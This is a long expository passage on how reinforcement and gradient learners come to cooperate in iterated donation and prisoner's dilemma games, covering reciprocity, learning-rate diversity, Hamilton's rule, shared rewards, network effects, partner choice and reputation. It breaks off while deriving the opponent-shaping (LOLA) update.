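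One reciprocator is often not enough. Returning to b = 3 and c = 1, suppose a learner near tit-for-tat, at (0.9, 0.05), plays a learner near always-defect, at (0.05, 0.05), and both follow their gradients at the same speed. Solving the equations above numerically gives this sequence:

1. The defector has a partner with s = 0.85, so cooperating more pays. Because the partner mostly defects at this point, the gradient acts mainly on the defector's q. The defector learns to cooperate after defections, not to return cooperation.
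2. The reciprocator now has a partner who cooperates more and more but does not reciprocate. Cooperating less pays, and because the partner often cooperates, the reciprocator's p falls quickly.
3. By the time the reciprocator's s drops below 1/3, the former defector has reached about (0.24, 0.67). Neither learner now has a reason to cooperate, and both end up defecting.

The reciprocator gives its partner a reason to cooperate, then removes that reason by exploiting the partner's cooperation. A naive learner cannot avoid this mistake because it does not anticipate its partner's updates.

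### Changing partners

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin found that selfish learners can do much better if they keep changing partners. They simulated populations of 1,000 gradient learners that used memory-one strategies and had the same learning rate. Two cooperators received 3 each and two defectors received 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector received 5 and the cooperator received 0. This prisoner's dilemma is not a donation game, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

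Each game lasted 10,000 rounds on average. Afterwards, each player adjusted its strategy slightly in the direction that would most have raised its payoff against that partner. In one version of the simulation, the same two players always played each other. In the other, the whole population formed new random pairs after every adjustment.

With fixed pairs, the average payoff settled slightly above 1, because nearly all pairs defected but a few cooperated. With changing partners, the average first fell and then climbed to 3, the payoff for full cooperation. The results were similar when the learners started from a more even spread of strategies and when they used local random search instead of exact gradients.

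McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin traced the cause in a version with reactive strategies and an infinite population. After 400 learning steps, many learners had moved towards always-defect, but some remained near tit-for-tat. By step 3,000, defectors were becoming more cooperative because they regularly met these reciprocators. By step 10,000, the learners reliably returned cooperation and forgave some defections, but too few to make exploiting them worthwhile.

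Reciprocators survive in a mixing population because they also meet one another, and these meetings push p and q back up. In a fixed pair, a reciprocator adapts only to its partner, so its reciprocity declines if that partner does not reciprocate. The number of steps each learner needs stays finite even as the population grows without limit.

Occasional changes of partner within a small group may not be enough to produce cooperation. When McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin divided the 1,000 learners into separate groups and shuffled partners only within each, groups slightly larger than two did not reliably cooperate, and there was no simple minimum group size for cooperation.

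Larger groups could also learn a more complicated form of cooperation. In a version of the game where mutual cooperation gave each player 3 but taking turns exploiting each other gave an average of 4, fixed pairs mostly defected, larger groups cooperated, and still larger groups learned to take turns. But changing partners was a disadvantage in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different options. Fixed pairs came close to the best average payoff by settling into complementary roles, which learners who kept changing partners found hard to do.

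### Fast and slow learners

Wolfe and Plotkin examined a population of 2,500 learners that all play one another at every step, in infinitely long donation games with b = 1 and c = 0.5. The learners then update simultaneously, each moving its reactive strategy in the direction that most raises its average payoff. To represent occasional mistakes, Wolfe and Plotkin kept p and q between 0.001 and 0.999. The starting strategies are spread evenly over this range, and the process is deterministic from there.

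The only difference between the two main simulations was the learning rate:

| | Equal rates | Varied rates |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.2 for every learner | Between 0.01 and 0.39, averaging 0.2 |
| Final strategies | Always-defect (0.001, 0.001) | Near generous tit-for-tat (0.999, 0.499) |
| Payoff per round | Almost 0 | Almost 0.5, the maximum |

In one-shot games like those of Bouteiller and colleagues, the learning rate affects little except the speed of learning, but here differences in learning rate determined whether the population cooperated at all. The population with varied rates went through four stages.

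At first the average partner does not reciprocate, because strategies with p above q are exactly as common as strategies with q above p. Every learner therefore lowers both p and q. Fast learners soon come close to always defecting, while slow ones have hardly changed. As defectors take over, the gradients of the remaining learners change direction. When partners cooperate only by mistake, in one round out of 1,000, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that started with a high p therefore lose their forgiveness (q) but keep almost all of their willingness to return cooperation (p).

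By this stage, every learner has the minimum q of 0.001, so learners almost never forgive, and they differ only in p. The population with equal rates also reaches this stage. Its average p is higher than that of the population with varied rates, but its highest p values are lower. The varied population has more defectors and more learners close to tit-for-tat.

To test whether this spread of p determines the outcome, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates at this point. The varied population still went on to generous tit-for-tat when they gave it equal, sufficiently low rates. Giving varied rates to the population that had learned at equal rates did not prevent it from ending in defection, because its most reciprocal strategies had already disappeared.

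**Cooperation returns.** Learners near tit-for-tat begin to forgive before any defector starts to cooperate. The faster defectors start cooperating around step 4,600, while the slower ones take a longer route through more forgiving strategies. By step 5,800 every learner has p = 0.999, and q averages 0.41.

Forgiveness (q) keeps rising until its average approaches 0.5, where s equals c/b. Some of the most forgiving learners then start returning cooperation less often (lowering p), which earns them more. The others respond by forgiving less, which makes exploitation less profitable, and most of the exploiters return to p = 0.999. At step 25,000, only one of the 2,500 learners has a lower p. Wolfe and Plotkin followed a smaller sample of the population for ten billion further updates, with learning rates 100 times as high, and the sample slowly moved closer to generous tit-for-tat.

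### How many reciprocators are enough

The gradient formulas explain why the learners near tit-for-tat move first. Take a population that contains only tit-for-tat players, at (0.999, 0.001), and defectors, at (0.001, 0.001). With Wolfe and Plotkin's payoffs, a learner gains from raising p or q only if the share of tit-for-tat players exceeds these values:

| Learner's current strategy | Share needed to raise p | Share needed to raise q |
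|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 33% | 50% |
| Tit-for-tat | Less than 0.001% | 0.8% |

The difference comes from echoes, the further acts of cooperation that follow from one act when both players reciprocate. Between two tit-for-tat players, s₁s₂ is 0.996, so one additional act of cooperation leads to about 250 in total. A tit-for-tat player's gains from a few partners like itself therefore outweigh its losses to a large majority of defectors. A defector doesn't return cooperation, so it gets no echoes and needs many more reciprocal partners for its gains to outweigh its losses.

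Wolfe and Plotkin's first theorem extends this reasoning to any distribution of p among learners who never forgive. It has two parts:

- If an always-defect learner would gain by raising p, then so would every other learner. As long as q stays at its minimum, the whole population reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps.
- If an upper bound on all the learners' gradients is negative, everyone lowers p and the population reaches always-defect in a finite number of steps. One population that meets this condition has 35% defectors and the rest spread evenly up to a p of about 0.72.

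Both parts hold for any mixture of learning rates. The proof relies on positive feedback. Once every learner is raising p, each learner's partners are more reciprocal at the next step, which strengthens the reason to raise p. The same happens in reverse when every learner is lowering p.

The theorem only partly explains the simulations. When the two populations first stopped forgiving, neither met the condition for defection or the condition for tit-for-tat. The population with equal rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900, and from then on it was certain to end in defection. The population with varied rates began to forgive before it met the condition for tit-for-tat, and the first part of the theorem does not cover learners whose q can change. Wolfe and Plotkin have no proof that this population must continue to generous tit-for-tat.

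### Recovering from disturbances

The second theorem shows that at the end of the process, when all learners have p = 0.999, q can stop changing only if everyone has q = 0.499, which makes s equal to c/b. A learner's gradient for q adds up gains from partners with s above c/b and losses from partners with s below it. Less forgiving learners give more weight to the gains, again because of echoes. Two learners with different values of q therefore cannot both have a gradient of zero, and if all learners share the same q, the gradient is zero only if s = c/b.

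At this point p also stops changing, because no learner can affect its payoff by changing its strategy. But the balance is not locally stable, so a slight disturbance can drive the population away from it. If every learner becomes slightly more forgiving, s drops below c/b and every learner can increase its payoff by cooperating less.

Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a population with equal learning rates cannot recover from such a shift if all its members start from the same displaced strategy and their steps are not too large. These learners stay identical, so each learner's partners have the same s as it does. When s is below c/b, they all reduce p and q together, and s stays below c/b. In a simulation of 250 learners with equal rates, raising everyone's q by one millionth was enough to move the population to always-defect.

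The population with varied learning rates also moved away from generous tit-for-tat after the same disturbance, but later returned. Its learners moved different distances, so they no longer shared one strategy. The slow learners kept a high p while the others moved towards defection. As in the original simulation, the slow learners made cooperation worthwhile again.

To test less uniform disturbances, Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 500 populations for each set of learning rates. In each population, they shifted the strategies of a random share of the 250 learners by up to 0.01 in random directions. No learner in any population returned to p = 0.999 when the learning rates were equal, but every learner in all 500 populations did when the rates varied.

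### Noise works in populations but not in pairs

Random shifts in the updates, like different learning rates, can keep learners from becoming alike. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave all learners the same rate but added a small random shift to every update, the population again ended up near generous tit-for-tat. This happened with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.05, although the larger shifts left the strategies more spread out.

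Noise did not help isolated pairs. Of 1,000 pairs of noisy learners, 98.9% cooperated in less than 5% of rounds by step 1,240, while the other 1.1% stayed close to full cooperation. The comparison is not exact, because the pairs had a learning rate of 0.02 instead of 0.2 and random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.001. Larger shifts might have had more effect. Still, the result fits the explanation that fixed pairs fail because, when noise makes one learner more reciprocal, its partner may learn to cooperate without learning to reciprocate.

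Barfuss and Meylahn's Q-learners cooperated in pairs when learning was noisy, but they could use win-stay lose-shift, which is not a reactive strategy. Their noise also came from learning on a limited sample of rounds rather than from random shifts in the strategy. Noise may therefore help some kinds of learners cooperate in pairs but not others.

Equal learning rates do not always lead to defection either, since the learners in McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's model all had the same rate and still cooperated once they changed partners. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute this cooperation to brief random encounters, whereas their own learners respond to the whole population at once. Random encounters cannot be the full explanation, because McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's infinite-population equation contains only the average update and also leads to cooperation. The two models also differ in their payoffs and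 starting strategies, either of which could affect how many reciprocators survive the initial spread of defection.

### Preserved diversity in place of mutation

Under selection, tit-for-tat players die out when defectors dominate a finite population and return only through mutation, as in the cycles that Imhof and colleagues studied. A gradient learner never abandons its strategy because another player gets a higher payoff. It moves away from the strategy at its own speed, so a slow learner that starts near tit-for-tat may still be close to it when reciprocating becomes advantageous.

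In Wolfe and Plotkin's population, slow learners preserve reciprocal strategies that selection would have to recreate through mutation. Fast learners help preserve these strategies by becoming defectors early, because a population of defectors hardly changes the slow learners' p. Once cooperation becomes advantageous, the fast learners are the first defectors to start cooperating.

But varied learning rates cannot fully replace mutation, because they create no new strategies. If every learner started at always-defect, each would have a negative gradient, and the population would stay there whatever the learning rates. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin make the same point about changing partners. A disturbance that turned every learner into a defector would therefore end cooperation permanently, whereas a population with mutation would eventually produce another reciprocator.

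Other learning methods can find reciprocal strategies without being given them. Zheng and colleagues describe work by Su and colleagues in which learning agents discovered a reciprocal strategy based on the last two rounds. It did better than most known strategies in pairwise games, and selection spread it until it dominated populations in which strategies evolved.

### Conditions for cooperation

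Wolfe and Plotkin simulated the donation game in 25 populations for each of many combinations of benefit b, cost c and spread of learning rates. Cooperation was more common at higher ratios of b to c. With a greater spread of learning rates, populations could cooperate at lower ratios, but at some ratios no amount of spread was enough to produce cooperation.

The outcome also depended on population size. Nearly all populations of 1,000 with the same settings ended the same way, and a sharp boundary separated the settings that led to cooperation from those that led to defection. Results were more mixed for populations of 10, and under many settings only a small or moderate share of these populations cooperated. A small population may by chance start with no learner that is both slow and reciprocal.

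The results also apply only to reactive strategies. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, report that players who use this strategy exploit unconditional cooperators, who would otherwise accumulate and attract defectors. Adding win-stay lose-shift could therefore make cooperation more secure. But memory-one strategies also include extortionate ones, and Wolfe and Plotkin note that these might change what happens once forgiveness has collapsed. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin found that memory-one learners did reach full cooperation by changing partners, so reciprocity without copying is possible in this larger set of strategies, at least for the payoffs they used.

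Wolfe and Plotkin also assume that every learner knows exactly how its average payoff against the population would change if it changed its strategy. A more realistic learner would estimate this from a sample of partners. They note that sampling would add noise, and that noise helped cooperation in their simulations. But they have not tested whether such learners would reach generous tit-for-tat or always-defect.

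## Kinship, neighbourhood, partner choice and reputation

Wolfe and Plotkin's learners learned to cooperate because enough of their partners returned help. Under kin selection, network reciprocity and indirect reciprocity, cooperators receive more help than defectors even if the partners they help don't return it. Natural selection responds to that difference whatever its cause, but a gradient learner responds only to the part that its own actions cause.

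### Hamilton's rule

Suppose partners in the donation game do not meet at random. Let P(C|C) be the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and P(C|D) the chance that a defector's partner does. The two types then earn:

- cooperator: b × P(C|C) − c
- defector: b × P(C|D)

Relatedness, r, is the difference P(C|C) − P(C|D). Cooperators therefore earn rb − c more than defectors, and the replicator equation becomes:

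dx/dt = x(1 − x)(rb − c)

Under Hamilton's rule, cooperation spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between actor and recipient, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and c is the fitness the actor loses. If b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed 1/3. Random pairing makes r zero, so rb is also zero and only the actor's loss remains.

Common descent is the usual source of relatedness. Suppose each individual meets a sibling with the same inherited strategy with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If r is 1/2 and only 1% of the population cooperates, a cooperator's partner cooperates 50.5% of the time and a defector's partner 0.5% of the time. The cooperator earns 0.515 on average and the defector 0.015. Cooperators therefore do better than defectors even when rare, whereas tit-for-tat players had to reach a minimum number first. In humans, full siblings have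 a relatedness of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8, so with these payoffs selection favours helping a sibling but not a cousin.

In the Price equation, selection favours cooperation when an individual's probability of cooperating covaries positively with its payoff. The payoff is b times its partner's probability of cooperating minus c times its own, so this covariance is (rb − c) times the variance in that probability, where r is now the covariance between partners' probabilities divided by the variance. Cooperation is therefore favoured when those who give more help also receive enough more help on average that rb exceeds c. Individuals don't have to recognise their relatives or influence what they do.

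### Why resemblance does not help a separate learner

Now take two separate policy gradient learners with identical policies, as alike as clones. After each round, a learner that cooperated moves its preference towards cooperating by its reward times 1 − x. A learner that defected moves it away from cooperating by its reward times x. At x = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the possible changes are:

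| Learner | Its twin | Reward | Change in preference for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | +1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | −0.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | −1.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average change is −0.25, and both twins become less cooperative.

For any x, the average change equals the covariance between the learner's reward and its own action. The learner receives b whenever its partner cooperates, but the partner draws its action separately, so the learner receives b just as often after defecting as after cooperating. Only the cost c depends on the learner's own action, so the gradient with respect to x is −c, however closely the partners resemble each other.

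Selection leads to a different result because it depends on how many offspring individuals leave compared with others in the population. If half of all pairs contained two cooperators and the other half two defectors, r would be 1, and the cooperators would leave more offspring. A learner's updates depend only on how its own actions do against its own partner, and defecting always earns it 1 more than cooperating.

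Resemblance between learners would help cooperation if they also shared random draws. If two copies used the same random number in a share ρ of rounds, they would choose the same action in those rounds, and the gradient would be ρb − c. Separate learners don't share random numbers unless a designer arranges it.

### When a whole policy plays its own copy

Some training methods evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. Evolution strategies, for example, make small random changes to all of a policy's parameters, score each changed policy over complete games, and move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. The result depends on which partners the changed policies play with.

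Suppose the current policy cooperates half the time and earns 1 against itself. A small change raises its probability of cooperating to 0.51:

| Partner of the changed policy | Payoff | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| The old policy | 3 × 0.50 − 0.51 = 0.99 | −1, or −c |
| A copy with the same change | 3 × 0.51 − 0.51 = 1.02 | +2, or b − c |

When a policy plays a copy of itself and the copy changes too, more cooperation raises the payoff, and training leads to full cooperation. If the changed policy plays its own copy in a share r of its games and the old policy in the rest, the slope of its payoff with respect to cooperation is rb − c. Training therefore increases cooperation when rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule again, although r here does not depend on ancestry.

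Both versions in the table are forms of self-play, so two projects could both report training by self-play while one increases cooperation and the other reduces it. In the one-shot game, the policy that learns to cooperate with its copies cooperates with every other policy too, so a defector who meets it earns 3.

### Shared parameters and shared rewards

Developers often let many agents use one neural network, which learns from the experience of all of them. In the one-shot game, the update credits each agent's action only with that agent's own reward, even though the agents are identical and so might seem perfectly related. Training adds up many such updates, each with a slope of −c.

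Sharing rewards has a stronger effect. If each learner receives the sum of both players' rewards, its cooperation costs the pair c and brings the pair b, so the slope is b − c even for learners with nothing in common. If a learner receives its own reward plus h times its partner's, the slope is hb − c:

| Training method | Slope | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, own rewards | −c | −1 |
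| One shared network, own rewards | −c | −1 |
| Own reward plus h times the partner's | hb − c | 0.5 if h = 1/2 |
| Sum of both rewards | b − c | 2 |
| Whole policy scored against its own copy | b − c | 2 |

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) uses the weighted reward. Each agent has a genotype, a list of ones and zeros, and h is the share of positions at which two agents match, so 1111 and 1110 have h = 3/4. The paper derives the condition hb > c for cooperation and identifies it as Hamilton's rule. With b = 3 and c = 1, the slope for these two agents is hb − c = 1.25.

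Other designers measure relatedness and fitness differently. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) replaces an organism's reproductive rate with an agent's rate of completing tasks, and bases relatedness on the agents' tasks and goals. *Maynard Smith revisited* rewards Q-learners in a signalling game with their inclusive fitness, which counts relatives' success as well as the agent's own. One player can send no signal, a weak signal with a penalty of 0.25 or a strong one with a penalty of 0.75, and the other chooses whether to help. The learners reach the equilibria that Maynard Smith's evolutionary model predicts.

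In all three designs, relatedness matters because the designer put it into the reward. Selection acts on actual associations between partners, so if relatives stopped meeting, helping would decline. A weight in a reward function stays the same whoever the partner is, so a learner with h = 3/4 still has a slope of 1.25 against a permanent defector. It therefore learns to cooperate and loses 1 per round.

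In experiments with many agents, sharing rewards supports cooperation. In *Local and global stimuli in reinforcement learning* (2021), players that learned from the results of their whole neighbourhood sustained cooperation, while players that learned only from their own results did not. Fan, Song and colleagues, in *Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation*, added a social payoff to the reward of Q-learners. They note that in most earlier studies, Q-learning failed to produce cooperation in well-mixed populations or on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

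The effect of sharing parameters is less clear. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) placed 900 agents on a square lattice, where each played a donation game with its four neighbours and received its own average payoff. The benefit b exceeded the cost c by 1, and c was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. In one version all the agents shared a single Q-network, and in the other they were split into ten random groups, each with its own network.

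The single network produced far more cooperation. Weng and Lee had to set their cut-off for the collapse of cooperation at 55% for the single network but only 15% for the ten networks. Their game was repeated, which may explain why this result appears to contradict the table. Each agent saw its own last move and those of its neighbours, so it could learn to reciprocate. Agents that share one network also change their behaviour together, as Bertrand and colleagues' learners did with their shared table of estimates, and so avoid the losses of cooperating alone. The ten networks also had less experience to learn from, since each served only 90 agents. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of relatedness from these other effects.

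Sharing a network also had a drawback, because cooperation steadily declined as exploration increased and the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting moved closer together. The ten networks sustained their lower level of cooperation more consistently. At high exploration, the range of costs at which they cooperated stopped shrinking and partly recovered. Giving the single network information about its exploration level and training progress made cooperation more robust.

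### Neighbours who copy

Network reciprocity produces relatedness without families, because successful strategies spread to neighbouring places. In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds k, the number of neighbours each individual has. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (Ezaki and Masuda, 2017) states that the theory assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs have only a small effect on who reproduces.

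The rule follows from comparing two rivals. Suppose a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with higher payoffs giving a slightly better chance. One of the competitors is a cooperator and another a defector:

1. The cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours, or kc in total.
2. Because offspring settle next to their parents, cooperators cluster. Leaving out the empty place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector has.
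3. That extra neighbour gives the cooperator b, so its advantage is b − kc.

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation succeeds on a ring, where k = 2, but not on a square lattice, where k = 4.

Whether selection favours cooperation depends on the order of birth and death. If an individual with a high payoff reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, the rivals are next to each other, so the defector receives b from the cooperator it competes with. This cancels the benefit of clustering and leaves the cooperator at a disadvantage of kc, so cooperation fails however large b is. If individuals instead compare themselves with their neighbours and may keep their own strategy, selection favours cooperation only when b/c exceeds k + 2.

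A learner that starts to cooperate doesn't copy its policy to its neighbours, so the clustering in step 2 has no obvious source. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) makes a similar point about people. Experiments had found that people respond to their neighbours' actions but not to their neighbours' payoffs, and in models with this behaviour, lattices gave cooperation no advantage. The paper suggests that the same may hold for any rule that ignores neighbours' payoffs, which would include most reinforcement learning.

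Q-learners on lattices mostly fit this prediction. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that defectors typically dominate when independent Q-learners play their nearest neighbours. The shape of the network also affects Q-learners less than it affects imitators. In *Learning and Innovative Elements of Strategy Adoption Rules Expand Cooperative Network Topologies*, cooperation depended strongly on the network when individuals copied their best-paid neighbour, but was similar across networks when they used Q-learning. Weng and Lee found nearly the same cooperation on a square lattice as on a random network where each player had four neighbours, although cooperation stayed low on a small-world network, which has a few long-distance links.

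### Neighbours who learn

Networks can still help learners that don't copy. Ezaki and Masuda simulated rings of 100 learners that repeat an action more often if its payoff exceeds a fixed aspiration level and less often if it falls short. Each learner played the donation game with its neighbours, choosing the same action for all of them. The learners kept their places in one set of rings and changed places at random after every round in the other.

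Keeping learners in fixed places increased cooperation when b/c was 6 and each learner had two neighbours, but not when b/c was 2. The advantage shrank as the number of neighbours grew. Ezaki and Masuda measured assortment as P(C|C) − P(C|D), the same quantity as r. Assortment was generally positive when fixed places increased cooperation, and about zero when learners changed places.

Clusters of cooperators can last without copying because learners become more likely to repeat an action when its payoff exceeds their aspiration level, which was 1 in the main simulations. When b = 6 and c = 1, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour and one defecting neighbour averages 6/2 − 1 = 2, so it becomes more likely to cooperate again. With b = 2, it averages 0 and becomes less likely to. Neighbours who keep their places can therefore keep each other cooperating, while moving them around breaks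 up these pairs. But the learners started with an 80% probability of cooperating, and most of the comparisons cover only the first 25 rounds. The results show that a fixed network can slow the loss of cooperation, but they do not show that it can start cooperation among defectors.

These clusters look more like reciprocity than like selection among neighbours, since each learner's cooperation encourages its neighbour to continue. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) interprets experiments with people the same way. In the two most recent large experiments, people cooperated when b/c exceeded the number of neighbours, as the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues predicts. But they essentially returned the help they had received in the previous round, whereas the rule assumes they copy successful neighbours. The paper concludes that fixed local ties support cooperation by making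 direct reciprocity possible.

A study by Wang, Shi and Zhou, which Zheng and colleagues review, suggests that local interaction alone does not produce spatial reciprocity among reinforcement learners. It appeared only when the agents both played and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods. A plausible reason is that local learning makes neighbours alike, and copying does this automatically. Results for copying are mixed. *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) cites an earlier lattice study in which cooperation failed when the two neighbourhoods differed too much in size, but in its own simulations a difference could increase cooperation.

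*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds a different benefit of sparse networks. Its agents play public goods games in groups, where a multiplier increases the contributions and the members share the result equally. In the one-shot version, defection is the only equilibrium on any network. In another version, each group has a prosperous state with multiplier M₁ and a degraded state with a lower multiplier M₂. Each defector makes degradation more likely, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Provided that γ(M₁ − M₂) is at least 1, Q-learners can sustain full cooperation if:

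group size < M₁ + γ(M₁ − M₂)

With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and very patient learners, the limit is 4.4. In simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common in larger groups. Small groups help because each member has more influence on the future state. Cooperation also emerged sooner when each agent belonged to fewer groups. Agents then had fewer games to learn from between updates, which made learning noisier and could help them escape mutual defection.

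### Choosing partners

A learner that can leave its partner has some influence over whom it meets. Russell and colleagues analysed this for policy gradient learners that cooperate with the same probability whatever their partner did before. Without partner choice, these learners all end up defecting. Under a rule called Out-for-Tat, two partners stay together only if both cooperate. Otherwise the learner gets a random new partner from the population. Russell and colleagues use a donation game with c added to every payoff, which doesn't affect the comparison between cooperating and defecting.

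Take an episode of two rounds. Let μ be the population's average probability of cooperating and V the variance of that probability among its members. The effect of cooperating follows in three steps:

1. If the learner defects in the first round, it always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ on average.
2. If the learner cooperates, it keeps a partner who also cooperated. More cooperative partners are more likely to stay, so the next partner cooperates with probability μ + V on average.
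3. Cooperating in the first round therefore adds bV to the second round's payoff. Cooperation costs c in each round, so its total advantage is bV − 2c.

Here V takes the place of relatedness. It measures how much more likely the next partner is to cooperate if the learner has just cooperated. The learner's own action causes this difference, so the gradient includes it. If everyone has the same probability of cooperating, V is zero and a new partner is no better or worse than the old one.

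The variance of a probability cannot exceed 1/4, which it reaches only if half the population always cooperates and half always defects. Cooperation can therefore have an advantage over two rounds only if b > 8c. Russell and colleagues state the condition as b > 4c, but their formula gives b > 8c, and the 4c threshold applies to long episodes. They show that whenever two rounds are enough to favour cooperation, its advantage over H rounds is at least (H − 1)(bV − c) − c. As H grows, this expression becomes positive if bV > c, which means b > 4c at the maximum variance.

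With b = 3 and c = 1, two rounds are never enough to favour cooperation, because its advantage is at most 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. Longer episodes could favour it, since a learner could benefit from a good partner for many rounds. Russell and colleagues used b = 3 and c = 0.1 in their simulations, which requires a variance above 0.067. A population spread evenly between 0 and 1 meets this condition, with a variance of 0.083.

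Even then, the population doesn't reach full cooperation in the model without noise. As the learners become more cooperative, they also become more alike, so V eventually falls to 2c/b and learning stops. A population with the greatest possible variance doesn't learn at all, because its members always cooperate or always defect, and policy gradient learners at either extreme don't change.

A reverse rule, under which partners stay together only if both defect, works equally well over two rounds. A learner that defects tends to keep uncooperative partners, so its next partner cooperates with probability μ − V on average. A learner that cooperates always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ on average, so the difference is again V.

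Noise can create the variance that partner choice requires. When Russell and colleagues started every learner's policy at 0.5, the policies stayed close together at a low learning rate. At a higher rate, random experience moved them apart and a group of cooperators formed. In another simulation, the starting variance was 0.05, below the formula's threshold, yet groups of cooperators and defectors emerged under both partner-choice rules, which suggests that the variance increased during learning. Each simulated population had 1,000 learners, and the model with noise closely matched the spread of their policies, though less well at high learning rates.

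In these simulations, the designers set the rule for leaving a partner. Russell and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents learned when to leave. The agents adopted Out-for-Tat because it protected them from exploitation, and cooperation emerged. Defection took over when the experimenters forced random matching.

### Reputation under a fixed norm

Indirect reciprocity also makes the help a learner receives later depend on its own actions, through its reputation. A social norm determines which actions earn a good reputation. Under the simplest norm, image scoring, a player earns a good reputation by helping and a bad one by refusing to help.

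*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* derives when Q-learners will keep helping under image scoring. Suppose everyone helps partners with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one. Players see a partner's reputation with probability v and otherwise assume that it is good. Refusing to help a good partner saves c now. In the next encounter, the partner notices the bad reputation with probability v and withholds b. Helping is therefore the better choice if:

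γvb > c

With b = 3, c = 1 and v = 0.9, the discount factor γ must exceed 0.37. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with γv in place of r, but the learner's own action causes the extra help.

In a simulation with b = 5 and c = 1, 100 learners started out defecting and learned to help partners with a good reputation. The simulation made them always defect against partners with a bad reputation, so their task was easier than learning the whole strategy. Image scoring gives players little reason to defect against these partners, since doing so damages their own reputation.

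More complex norms avoid this problem by treating such refusals as justified. They can take into account the partner's reputation and the player's own, as well as the action. Evolutionary theorists have identified eight combinations of norm and strategy, known as the leading eight, that sustain cooperation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds that all eight are stable for Q-learners if players nearly always see reputations and γ exceeds c/b. In simulations where the designers supplied the norm, learners that began by always defecting could reach each of the eight strategies.

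### Learning the norm as well

A fixed norm is not always enough to produce cooperation. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which populations of reinforcement learners settled into inefficient equilibria, even though a central reputation scheme should in theory have supported stable cooperation. The paper concludes that reputation alone is not a strong factor in the emergence of cooperation.

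This conflicts with the simulations of the leading eight, but a cooperative equilibrium can be stable and still be hard to reach. The learners that succeeded valued future rewards almost as much as immediate ones (γ = 0.999) and updated their estimates from small batches of games, which may have helped them leave mutual defection. Their success under these settings doesn't show that learners would usually find the same strategies.

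The task is harder if agents also have to learn the norm. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos and colleagues (2021) gave each Q-learner a private norm and studied whether the population could agree on how to assign and interpret reputations. According to *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024), cooperation in that study could last when some agents did not learn and the learners also practised through introspective self-play.

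A good reputation has no value if nobody acts on it. In a population of defectors, a learner that starts to help loses c and receives nothing, whatever its reputation. Agents with fixed behaviour can solve this problem by rewarding a good reputation from the start. Self-play may also help, because an agent whose norm denies help to others is also denied help by its copies. The same effect favoured cooperation when a whole policy played its copy.

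In the model in *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation affects how agents use social information when they learn. This promotes cooperation without any direct reward for cooperative acts, so reputation doesn't have to work through the threat of losing future help.

Cooperation through reputation can also be unfair. Smit and Santos gave their learners a fixed norm and let them take a partner's group into account. The population could learn to cooperate and still treat the groups unequally.

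## Opponent shaping

A reciprocal gradient learner can stop reciprocating and exploit a cooperative partner, because it calculates each update as if the partner's policy were fixed. Opponent shaping drops that assumption. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate how another player learns, and so how it behaves afterwards. Researchers call the other player the opponent even when both could gain by cooperating.

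Reciprocity within a game affects the partner's next move, while shaping affects how the partner next updates its policy. When a tit-for-tat player answers a defection with a defection, the next round changes but both policies stay the same. Between games, a naive learner adjusts its p and q to raise its payoff, in a direction that depends on how the other player behaved. Reciprocity gains nothing from a partner that will always defect, but it can gain a lot from one that defects now and is still learning, because a degree of reciprocity above c/b turns that partner's gradient towards cooperation.

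### The LOLA update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first learning rule that uses this effect, known as LOLA. To keep the notation simple, let the learner have one parameter u and its partner one parameter v, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. The rule follows in four steps:

1. A naive learner raises V₁(u, v). A LOLA learner raises V₁(u, v + Δv), its payoff after the partner's next update.
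2. It assumes that the partner is a naive learner with step size η, so Δv = η × ∂V₂/∂v.
3. For a small Δv, the payoff after the update is approximately V₁ + Δv × ∂V₁/∂v.
4. Differentiating with respect to u gives the ordinary gradient plus a shaping term.

With δ as the learner's own step size, the result is:

change in u = δ × [∂V₁/∂u + η × ∂V₁/∂v × ∂²V₂/∂u∂v]

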